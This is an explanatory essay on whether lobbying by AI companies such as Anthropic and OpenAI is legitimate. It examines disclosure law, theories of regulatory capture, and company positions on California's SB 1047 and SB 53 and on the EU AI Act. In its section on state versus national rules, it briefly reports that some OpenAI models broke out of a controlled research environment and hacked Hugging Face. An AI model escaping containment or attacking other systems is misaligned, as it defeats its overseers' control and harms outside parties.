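# Is lobbying by AI companies legitimate? Why companies lobby for the rules they prefer, and whether democracies can absorb it

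## What lobbying is, and the argument that it is legitimate

Lobbying is the attempt to influence officials' decisions on laws, rules or contracts on behalf of an organised interest. Companies, trade unions, charities and city governments all do it. Lobbyists can approach officials directly, which is called inside lobbying, or try to influence them through public opinion, advertising or mobilised citizens, which is called outside lobbying. In the United States, organisations spent more than four billion dollars on lobbying in 2023, according to figures from a non-profit that tracks political money, cited in *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025).

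AI companies started lobbying recently. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hired its first in-house lobbyist in 2023, according to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and its rival Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Both are frontier AI developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models, as do Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI.

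Critics object to AI companies' lobbying for different reasons. The technology journalist Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused Anthropic of trying to write its own laws and called its proposal a self-serving joke. The columnist Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that big business has no need to capture AI regulation because it created that regulation in the first place. A common reply to both is that every company and interest group pushes for the rules it thinks best, and democratic government decides among their competing demands.

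### Definitions and channels

Lobbying has no agreed definition. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, cites the Council of Europe's definition, a "concerted effort to influence policy formulation and decision-making" to get a particular result. Scholars' definitions vary in breadth, and Kaplan, Levy and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Does Corporate Lobbying Benefit Society?* that they tend to match the scholars' views on whether lobbying is good. Defenders of corporate lobbying usually define it as passing useful information to policymakers, while critics define it as one part of corporate influence, which works together with donations, think tanks and campaigns. *Lobbying and the responsible firm* uses a narrower definition than either, which covers only lobbying by a company's own officers. It places the work of hired consultants and trade associations in a wider category,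 corporate political activity.

The definition of lobbying matters because a defence of giving officials information does not automatically justify paying for advertisements against them. It seems safer to define lobbying broadly and distinguish between its channels.

The most familiar forms of lobbying are meetings and calls, and lobbyists often also hand over a clause, an amendment or a whole bill for an office to use. These drafts are useful because the average congressional office has only about 15 aides, according to Bombardini and Trebbi, while the Congress of 2023 to 2025 had 19,315 bills and resolutions before it. Companies also file public comments when an agency proposes a rule, and they testify before committees. Trade associations pool their members' money and lobby in their own name. Advertising campaigns urge citizens to contact their representatives.

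In the United States a company may not give its own money to a candidate, but it can sponsor a political action committee (PAC) that collects limited contributions from staff and shareholders. It can also give to charities and advocacy groups and, since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010, fund super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Election spending is a borderline case of lobbying, since it affects who the officials are and what they have to fear. But companies use it for the same ends as their other channels of influence, so any defence of that influence has to address it.

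A company can influence a politician without spending money. Bombardini and Trebbi describe a company that threatens to fund a challenger in a politician's next primary. If the politician believes the threat and gives in, the company never spends the money, so there is no payment for anyone to find.

### What disclosure rules cover

American disclosure law covers only some of these channels. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, whose definitions are in the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, centres on the "lobbying contact". The Act defines this as a communication on a client's behalf to a member of Congress, a congressional employee or a senior executive official about legislation, federal rules, programmes and contracts, or appointments that need Senate confirmation. A lobbyist is someone who is paid to make more than one such contact for a client and who spends at least 20 percent of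 their work for that client on lobbying over three months.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), an organisation with in-house lobbyists must register once its lobbying expenses exceed $16,000 a quarter, and a lobbying firm must register once its lobbying income from a client exceeds $3,500 a quarter. Registrants report every quarter which specific issues and bills they lobbied on, which chambers and agencies they contacted, which lobbyists were active, and their lobbying income or expenses to the nearest $10,000.

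The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count speeches, articles and other material for the public as lobbying contacts. It also excludes congressional testimony, written comments on a proposed rule, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. Some of these are on the public record anyway, so leaving them out loses little. Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) also lists grassroots lobbying among the exclusions, which is harder to justify on that ground. Under the House guidance, a registrant that pays for advertisements asking citizens to contact Congress counts the cost of planning the campaign but not the media fees, which may well be the larger part.

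Trade associations create another gap in disclosure. The filing lists the association as the client, and lists a member company only if that company helps direct the lobbying and contributes more than $5,000 a quarter towards it. A company that only pays dues is not listed there, but if it is itself a registrant, it must include the lobbying share of those dues in its own total.

Bombardini and Trebbi see a more basic omission in the reports, which connect a client to a lobbyist but not the lobbyist to a particular politician. The reports also rarely show what the lobbyist said or which side the client took. Bombardini and Trebbi also describe the "Daschle loophole", which lets people who stay under the 20 percent line avoid registering as lobbyists. It is named after Tom Daschle, a former senator who joined a lobbying firm in 2005 as a "special policy adviser". The loophole probably hides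 people more than money, at least where the client is already a registrant, because such a company must count all its lobbying costs, including the plane ticket of a chief executive who flies in to lobby an official.

The European Union defines lobbying more broadly but enforces its rules less strictly. Under the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union), the EU Transparency Register covers meetings, consultations, communication campaigns, grassroots initiatives, position papers, amendments and open letters. It excludes legal advice on compliance, answers to direct requests for facts, and spontaneous or purely social meetings. Registration is voluntary, as the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) explains, but each institution requires it for certain activities.

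The European Court of Auditors examined how the EU Transparency Register worked between 2019 and 2022, and considered developments up to September 2023. Unregistered lobbyists could meet individual members of the European Parliament and most staff below the rank of director-general. The main penalty was removal from the register. The secretariat removed about 990 registrants a year, mostly after data checks or missed updates. Only six removals followed a complaint and an investigation. Registrants chose their own category, which determined how much they had to disclose about their funding. In November 2025 the register posted a working group's list of measures for a possible revision.

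### Five cases

Suppose an AI company wants to change a bill. The table sorts five things it might do, without judging any of them.

| Case | Inside or outside | What bears on the official | Trace in US federal lobbying reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter on the bill | Outside | A public argument | No contact to report; the letter is public |
| Private draft amendment | Inside | Ready-made text | Issue, bill number and chamber, but neither the text nor the recipient |
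| Threat to leave the jurisdiction | Inside if private, outside if made in the press | An economic cost | The subject at most; nothing if the threat goes to state officials |
| Gift to an advocacy group | Outside | Another organisation's voice | Usually none, unless the donor helps direct the group's lobbying |
| Super PAC advertisement | Outside | The prospect of winning or losing office | None; election law has its own filings |

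An official can ignore the letter or the draft without losing anything, except perhaps a good idea. The threat and the advertisement add a penalty for deciding against the company. Pressure and secrecy don't always go together. The advertisement is as public as the open letter, while the draft and the gift may stay unknown for years. A rule that only requires openness would therefore still allow the pressure in the advertisement, and a rule that only forbids pressure would still allow the secret draft.

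A recent example of a private draft is the AI safety bill that Anthropic had been pitching to lawmakers, which Politico revealed on October 16, 2026 (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also preempt (override) some state AI laws. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the draft contained proposals the company had been putting to federal and state lawmakers since June. Safety advocates could criticize the wording only because the text had leaked. After they did, the company said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in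 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### Three questions about legitimacy

People who disagree about such cases are often answering different questions. One person may ask whether the act is permissible, such as whether this company may send this draft or make this threat. Another may ask whether the system that allows such acts is fair to everyone with a stake in the outcome. Both may slide into asking whether the resulting policy is good. Legitimacy means the moral standing of the act or the system, as distinct from its legality and from the merits of the policy.

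Kaplan and colleagues mention a case in which the policy, the company's act and the political system may deserve different judgements. In some American states, officials removed the Confederate flag, the emblem of the slaveholding side in the Civil War, when a business threatened to leave the community. Many people think that outcome was good. The threat may have been permissible too, since a firm is normally free to choose where it operates. But residents who wanted the flag gone could not threaten to take jobs away, and it is hard to call a system fair if officials act for the employer and not for them. If a company instead threatened to leave unless officials repealed an AI safety rule, the judgement of the policy might reverse, even though the act and the system would be the same.

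In its account of responsible lobbying, *Lobbying and the responsible firm* similarly separates what a company asks for, how it asks, and the political environment. It adds the company's internal organisation as a fourth consideration.

### The argument in four premises

The common defence of AI companies' lobbying can be set out like this:

1. A company usually asks for rules it believes are better, and an interest in the outcome does not disqualify it from asking.
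2. Those affected by a rule may press for the one they prefer, companies included.
3. Rival lobbies and officials' own judgement keep any one lobby from distorting policy.
4. Frontier AI developers do not differ from other lobbies in a way that matters.

*Conclusion:* lobbying by frontier AI developers is as legitimate as anyone's.

Public bodies accept much of this argument. On the EU Transparency Register's website, the EU institutions call their dealings with interest groups "a legitimate and necessary part of the decision-making process", provided the process is open. The OECD's *Recommendation on Principles for Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2010) comes with a statement that lobbyists represent valid interests and bring needed data, followed by a warning about monopolies of influence. When it presented its 2024 recommendation, the OECD also warned against lobbying that deceives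 decision-makers or skews democratic processes towards narrow groups.

**Premise 1** combines a claim about motives with a claim about ethics. The first is that companies mostly mean what they say, as when Anthropic's spokesperson called the contents of its draft "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The second is that having a stake in an issue does not discredit a person's case. Nurses have a stake in rules on hospital staffing, and nobody thinks they should keep quiet about them. But interest shapes belief, so a company can sincerely mistake what suits it for what is better. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, read the draft as a victory of the company's business interests over its professed safety concerns. That is a judgement about the text, and it could be right even if everyone who wrote the draft was sincere.

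**Premise 2** has wide support, including from some critics of the industry. The EU agreement defends dialogue with interest groups because it lets them present their views on decisions that may affect them and adds to the evidence behind policy. The Center for AI Policy grants that AI companies have legitimate business interests and should be included in policy discussions, and objects only to lobbying against all mandatory safeguards. A sceptic can still reply that a company is not a citizen, and that its owners, staff and customers can already speak for themselves without the company's money backing some of them.

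**Premise 3** relies on pluralism, the view that competition among many organised groups yields acceptable policy because no single group dominates. In their case for lobbying, Kaplan and colleagues argue that a group that stands to lose from a proposal has a reason to bring officials contrary information, and that astute politicians know a self-interested claim may be biased. But the people a bad rule would harm are often too numerous and scattered to organise, so no rival lobby forms. The premise also addresses only checks on "any one lobby", which leaves out the case where several companies that fight over most bills want the same thing from the next one.

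**Premise 4** makes the argument specific to AI. Without it, the argument would apply equally to other industries, such as dairy farming. Its opponents answer that frontier developers know things about their own systems that neither officials nor rivals can check, and that a mistake in the rules could cause harm that later laws would not repair.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that AI companies' lobbying is "as legitimate as anyone's", which could hold even if corporate lobbying in general were illegitimate. Someone could also accept every premise and still reject the conclusion on grounds of political equality, arguing that citizens are owed an equal opportunity to influence collective decisions and that influence is plainly unequal. According to an analysis reported by The Good Lobby (2026), a group that campaigns for fairer access to officials, individual companies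 had 40 percent of the meetings with European commissioners' offices in 2025, trade associations 29 percent and non-governmental organisations 16 percent.

Those are counts of meetings, and a meeting may change nothing. Public suspicion is common, but it isn't proof either. In a 2023 OECD survey, 43 percent of people across its member countries thought their government would be likely to accept a corporation's demand for a policy that helped its industry and harmed society. Still, the objection does not depend on showing that lobbying made any particular policy worse. A citizen who never had a comparable chance to be heard could accept premise 3, that policy escapes distortion, and still have a complaint.

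## Why companies lobby for rules they say are better

Premise 1's claim that companies mostly believe in the rules they ask for is hard to test. Companies put their requests in letters and filings, but mostly not their reasons, and the same letter may please both a chief executive who fears a catastrophe and an investor who only cares about revenue.

### Four motives for one request

Suppose a frontier AI developer asks for a law that makes every large developer publish its safety tests. The simplest motive is profit, if the developer expects to earn more with the law than without it. Its leaders may also think that untested models are dangerous. They may believe this partly because it suits them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people look harder for flaws in an unwelcome argument than in a welcome one.

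The remaining motive is to get a rule that binds rivals too. Two developers might both want to spend an extra month testing each model. But if only one does, the other reaches customers a month earlier, so each has a reason to skip the extra testing even though both would prefer that neither did. If a law requires the extra month from both, neither falls behind the other by taking it.

Anthropic used this argument for SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic (2025) wrote that without the law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made a similar argument in a press release, saying it would create a level playing field by turning voluntary commitments into requirements.

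This motive is hard to separate from profit. A developer that already publishes its tests has almost no extra work when publication becomes compulsory, while a rival that publishes nothing has to start from scratch. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it acknowledged that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Such a law can stop careless companies from undercutting a careful one, and it also imposes higher compliance costs on them.

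### Why an industry might want regulation

Economists have a well-known reason to doubt companies that ask for regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...".

Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. A government can hand out subsidies, keep new competitors out, hold back substitutes (such as margarine, for butter producers) and fix prices. Control over entry was often worth more to an industry than cash. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost the country at least $5 billion a year. Half that sum in cash would have pleased them just as much, except that they would have had to share it with every newcomer to refining.

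Consumers tolerate this because each loses only a little and can leave the organising to others, which is the collective action problem. Stigler adopted the economist Mancur Olson's conclusion that a compact group of producers will overcome this problem more easily (ProMarket, 2021).

Stigler's worked example was trucking. By the early 1930s trucks were taking freight from the railways, and every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks threatened the railways less over long distances. This fits the idea that railways used weight limits against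 a rival. But we would also expect officials who only wanted to protect the highways to allow heavier trucks where roads were good.

People often cite Stigler's article for more than it proves. It never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. The article also allows for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) adds that the argument is a reason not to presume regulation good before working out who pays and who benefits, not proof that regulation is bad. Campaigns against regulation deserve the same scrutiny, because a federal law that stops states from regulating an industry also uses government power on that industry's behalf.

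Stigler's theory largely leaves out people who support a rule on principle. The economist Bruce Yandle included them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he had noticed that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that economists would get rid of them. He explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers because the laws shut down their legal competition. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer. Yandle went on to find the same alliance in fields from environmental policy to interstate trucking, according to a later account from the Cato Institute.

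The coalition behind SB 53 could fit this description. An analysis by the California State Assembly listed civil society, labour and AI safety groups among the bill's supporters, along with one frontier developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's support doesn't make it the bootlegger, because a company can profit from a safety law and also believe in it, while Yandle's bootleggers had no interest in sobriety.

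### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and fixed compliance costs are the simplest case. Suppose a rule requires every developer, whatever its size, to spend $20 million a year on audits, lawyers and paperwork. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a firm with sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent for one with sales of $100 million. The smaller firm might have to close because of a rule that barely affects the larger one.

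The large firm does not automatically come out ahead, because it also has to pay the $20 million. If it keeps 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it needs $100 million of new sales to break even, so it would have to take over everything the small firm used to sell. The strategy makes more sense against a small rival that is about to become large, which can happen quickly in AI. Anthropic's chief executive reported that its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months (Amodei, 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*).

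If the same rule exempts small firms, those with revenue below $500 million, the firm just above the threshold pays the largest share of its revenue, 4 percent. The rule can still discourage a company from growing past the threshold, but it no longer threatens the firm that has $100 million in sales.

### How much a position reveals

One way to weigh a company's support for a rule is to compare how likely that support would be under different motives. A sincere company thinks the rule would benefit the public, while a rent-seeking one wants to gain through government favour rather than better products. Suppose the sincere company would support a given safety rule with probability 0.8 and the rent-seeking company with probability 0.6, a ratio of about 1.3. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely should, after seeing a company support the rule, raise the probability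 that it is sincere only slightly, from 50 to 57 percent.

If the rule exempts small rivals, the sincere company would still support it with probability 0.8. A company that wanted to burden those rivals would have little reason to support it, so its probability might fall to 0.1. Support is then 8 times as likely from the sincere company, so someone who started at even odds would now put the probability that the company is sincere at 89 percent. All these probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 0.1.

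| What the company supports | Probability if sincere | Probability if rent-seeking | Ratio | Chance of sincerity, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety rule | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% |
| A safety rule that exempts small rivals | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| The same exemption, if rent-seekers often accept it | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67% |

There are good reasons to think the true figure might be closer to 0.4. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 percent. A company that wanted a rule for selfish reasons might therefore accept an exemption for small firms to get it passed. It might also want to avoid suspicion. "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition," Amodei said of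 SB 53, in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. The rivals it worries about may also be too big to qualify for the exemption.

An observer also cannot use the ratio to tell whether a company reached its belief fairly or talked itself into a convenient one, since it would act the same way in either case. The observer should not multiply the ratio again for each new endorsement, because a company that has settled on a strategy will repeat its endorsements.

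Opposition to a rule is just as ambiguous. A company that thinks a bill would do harm and a company that only wants to save money would both write to the governor against it. A company's position is better evidence of its motives when the company loses something by holding it, or when the position changes.

### The EU AI Act talks of 2023

In the spring of 2023 the European Parliament moved to put duties on the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers would have had to show they had done what they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias, and lower their environmental impact.

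Technology companies publicly called for AI regulation while privately resisting any rules for foundation models, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023). The chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all travelled to Europe to meet senior policymakers, and OpenAI lobbied against classifying its GPT models as high-risk, which would have brought stricter requirements. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, wrote the article. Much of its evidence concerns who held meetings, not what they asked for, such as the finding that industry had 86 percent of high-level Commission officials' meetings on AI that year.

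Still, the episode fits poorly with the idea that large developers welcome regulation as a barrier against small ones. The Parliament's proposal offered them such a barrier, and by this account they fought it. Two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, fought it too. Mistral put Cédric O, a former French minister, in charge of its EU relations, and he played a key role in pushing the French government to oppose the rules. Because large and small companies were on the same side, a wish to avoid costs seems to explain their lobbying better than a wish to raise rivals' costs.

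### SB 1047

The companies' positions on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, are easier to check because the companies stated them in letters. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. In its earlier form, it required their developers to adopt safety and security protocols, created a state agency to issue guidance, and let the state sue a developer before any harm occurred.

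On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support the bill only with amendments. It agreed that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it asked legislators to drop the new agency and let developers decide what their protocols contained. It also wanted the state to act before harm occurred only if a developer had no protocol, ignored its protocol or made false statements, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. In return, a developer whose poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic also asked that developers have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and that whistleblower protections exclude contractors.

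Most of these amendments would have lowered Anthropic's cost of complying with the bill. The liability clause might not have, and a company that only wanted to save money had little reason to propose it. On the other hand, Anthropic expected serious misuse of AI within perhaps one to three years, which raises the question of why it wanted the state to wait to act until a disaster was imminent or had happened. Anthropic answered that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might lock in bad ones. That argument is reasonable, but it also suited Anthropic's interests, and an outsider can't tell whether the company was persuaded by its merits or its convenience.

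On August 21, after legislators had adopted many of the amendments, two developers sent letters about the bill. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this, and that the burden was probably manageable "for companies like ours". OpenAI (2024) told Wiener, who had also written this bill, that it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier models.

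According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. That is mostly fair. OpenAI asked for no change to any clause, though it objected to state agencies handling national security risks and warned that engineers would leave California. It also supported three bills in Congress that, by its description, would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research resources and fund AI education. None of these measures sounds like a binding safety duty on OpenAI. Anthropic agreed that national security risks might in theory be best handled federally, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

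Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 start-up founders joined the incubator Y Combinator in a letter against it, according to Local News Matters. Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*). Meta had a direct interest in this because it released models that anyone could download and modify.

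The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the raising-rivals'-costs argument, writing that large companies had "armies of lawyers" for compliance while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. It also argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups. Several start-ups it had funded had raised more than that for training, and the bill also applied to companies that modified someone else's covered model. Since the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year, more companies would cross any fixed computing threshold. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 20 months.

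Andreessen Horowitz said in the letter that it held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, so its warning about start-ups also applied to its own portfolio. That financial interest does not make its arithmetic wrong. The opposition also resembled Yandle's coalition in reverse, because founders who feared for their small companies were on the same side as Google and Meta, which could easily have afforded to comply. Newsom vetoed the bill.

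### SB 53 and the exemption for smaller companies

SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, relied on disclosure rather than state standards and resembled what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier. Developers wrote their own safety frameworks and had 15 days to report an incident, and whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors. The maximum civil penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's request shaped the bill, because a working group that Newsom convened after the veto also recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

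The best evidence for Anthropic's sincerity is probably SB 53's treatment of small companies. Amodei wrote that the bill exempted any company with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. The enacted law is slightly less generous, since a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has some reporting duties. But it spares most start-ups the paperwork, which would be an unusual choice if the aim were to crush them. OpenAI, Google and Meta can afford the fixed cost of compliance as easily as Anthropic can, so any competitive harm would fall mainly on companies growing towards the $500 million threshold.

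Andreessen Horowitz kept to its position, and its representative Collin McCune warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups", according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025). For the warning to hold despite the exemption, the law would have to harm startups in a different way than the firm's 2024 letter described. It might squeeze companies as they grow, or other states might pass their own versions without an exemption.

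OpenAI's global affairs chief wrote to Newsom in August 2025 (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter proposed that California presume companies compliant with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers, PYMNTS reported. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code. The proposal would have avoided duplicate paperwork, which is a sensible aim, but it would also have let OpenAI meet the new law with a commitment it had already made. Anthropic's support for SB 53 invites the same suspicion of self-interest, since that law required much of what Anthropic already did.

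Meta's position was less clear. Its spokesperson would not comment on whether it opposed any of the bills then before Newsom, but said that states had proposed many poorly crafted ones (ArcaMax, 2025). Meanwhile, Çelebi (2025) reported in *New Meta PAC backs candidates opposing strict AI rules* that Meta was setting up a super PAC to back California candidates critical of laws like SB 53. Trade associations can make companies' positions even harder to trace, because an association's position does not show which of its members asked for it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it.

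### State laws or a national standard

By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both said they preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws. They disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium because, in Amodei's words, it would have "blocked any action without offering a federal alternative". OpenAI (2025) emphasised the drawbacks of waiting for harmonised rules, and warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then in state legislatures could slow innovation without improving safety.

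The patchwork argument has some force. If ten states each required a separate $2 million audit, the total cost would be $20 million, as in the example above, and would again fall hardest on small firms. But the value of preempting state laws depends on the national law that replaces them. A company can object to fifty different standards whether it wants one good national standard or none at all.

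In 2026 this became an election issue. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz's two founders and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned for a single national framework and against legislators who wanted tougher rules. One of the PAC's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, which puts safety duties on large developers in that state. Stan noted that the industry was divided and that Anthropic had restricted its own contribution to policy education. But the draft federal bill Anthropic was circulating in October 2026 would also override some state laws, so the companies may be closer on preemption than their campaigns suggest.

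OpenAI then changed its position on regulation in California. In July 2026 some of its models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. By late August OpenAI was asking California for more regulation, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. On September 9 it endorsed four bills awaiting Newsom's decision, according to Nair (2026). They covered independent risk assessments, standards for AI auditors, child safety and AI-driven biological threats.

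OpenAI's support for the child safety bill departed little from its earlier positions. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that the bill built on measures the company had long supported, and in 2024 OpenAI had accepted that states could legislate on targeted problems such as deepfakes. The biological threats bill is different, because in 2024 OpenAI had named biological weapons among the risks that the federal government should manage. The hack may have changed its leaders' minds, or they may have needed to win back trust. Either could explain the endorsement, so the endorsement alone doesn't show which is right. Brockman's funding of a campaign against state rules also makes it harder to say what "OpenAI" wanted that year.

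It is also hard to tell why a company asks for a delay. The EU's Digital Omnibus of 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A company that thought the technical standards were not ready and a company that wanted two more years without compliance costs would both have welcomed the postponement.

### The capture charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of bad faith was a response to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published in October 2025. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) summarised the essay as arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on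 Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), he also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing". In a fuller reply a week later, Amodei pointed to the $500 million exemption and wrote that damaging start-ups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. This argument covers most start-ups, which build products on models like Anthropic's, but not those that compete with Anthropic by training their own frontier models or by offering open ones that customers can run without paying Anthropic.

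The dispute resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House role. Sacks repeated the capture charge on a podcast, and Amodei answered that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Sacks then warned that an AI regulator would become "a DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that license drivers), with long queues of models waiting for approval.

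The objection about queues is stronger than the claim about motive. An exemption based on revenue protects a small company from paperwork, but waiting for approval takes time, and a rich company may cope with a six-month delay better than a poor one. How much this matters depends on the proposal. SB 53 has no approval queue, since developers publish their frameworks and reports without waiting for permission. The objection would apply much more strongly to a law that required a licence before release.

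Kahn answered Sacks by pointing to other regulated trades. Restaurants in San Francisco must follow food safety and labour rules, and chains probably find it easier to comply than family businesses, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is less reassuring about frontier AI, where the cost of computing power already keeps the number of competitors small.

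Some versions of the capture charge would also apply to sincere companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies Stigler's theory to AI and argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to shift in favour of established firms, because those firms are better organised than the public. On this view, the exemption in SB 53 might be sincerely meant and still erode over the years. Dickinson concludes that general law, such as liability for harm, usually serves better than new AI statutes. But established firms can also lobby over liability, and Stigler's theory gives no reason to expect them to be less organised when they do.

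Drawing on long experience of corporate spin, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's Clark and Amodei believed what they said. That is one journalist's impression, but Sacks offered no direct evidence of their motives either. His charge rests on the observation that fear of AI might be good for Anthropic's business, which would be true whether or not the fear was justified.

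### Whether competition leaves room for conviction

Some critics think this inquiry is beside the point, because only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Investors and large technology companies pay for the enormous computing power needed to train the best models, and they expect a return. A developer that gave up profit for safety would lose that funding to a rival that didn't. The critics conclude that the developers that survive will act like profit-maximisers, whatever their founders believe, and will oppose binding rules or shape them to suit themselves.

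This can happen without anyone lying. A company can hire policy staff who sincerely care about safety, let them publish whatever doesn't harm the business, and veto the rest. Staff who value their salary, shares and influence may learn not to propose anything the company would veto. The usual example of investors' power is the OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. It failed within days, after Microsoft, the main investor, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him.

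If the argument is right, a company's policy positions should follow from its finances. But Anthropic and OpenAI were in much the same business and both depended on outside money for computing power, yet they reached different conclusions about the same bill in their letters of August 21, 2024. The difference could be explained afterwards by saying that Anthropic sells itself on safety and OpenAI did not need to, but that explanation is weak because it could have fit the opposite result just as easily. Leaders also have more freedom than the argument assumes. Nobody knows which rules will be profitable five years from now, and leaders can follow their convictions where the financial advantage is unclear.

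The argument is stronger if premise 1 is replaced with a weaker claim that the record supports. Companies may well believe in the rules they ask for, but they choose them from among rules that would not seriously threaten their business. None of the positions described here would have seriously threatened the business of the company that took it. Anthropic cautiously supported SB 1047 once it judged the burden feasible for itself, and it endorsed SB 53 when the law matched its existing practice.

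### Whether sincerity matters

Proof that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, or that OpenAI's endorsements in 2026 were only damage control, would not necessarily settle whether the companies' lobbying was legitimate. California's legislators, for example, had to decide whether developers should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. The right answer depends on how incidents unfold and how quickly the state could respond, not on why Anthropic preferred 15 days.

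A selfish motive does not normally make asking impermissible, either. If officials had to turn away everyone with a selfish motive, they would hear from very few people and would have to judge motives that people may not know themselves. Premise 1 seems right on this point.

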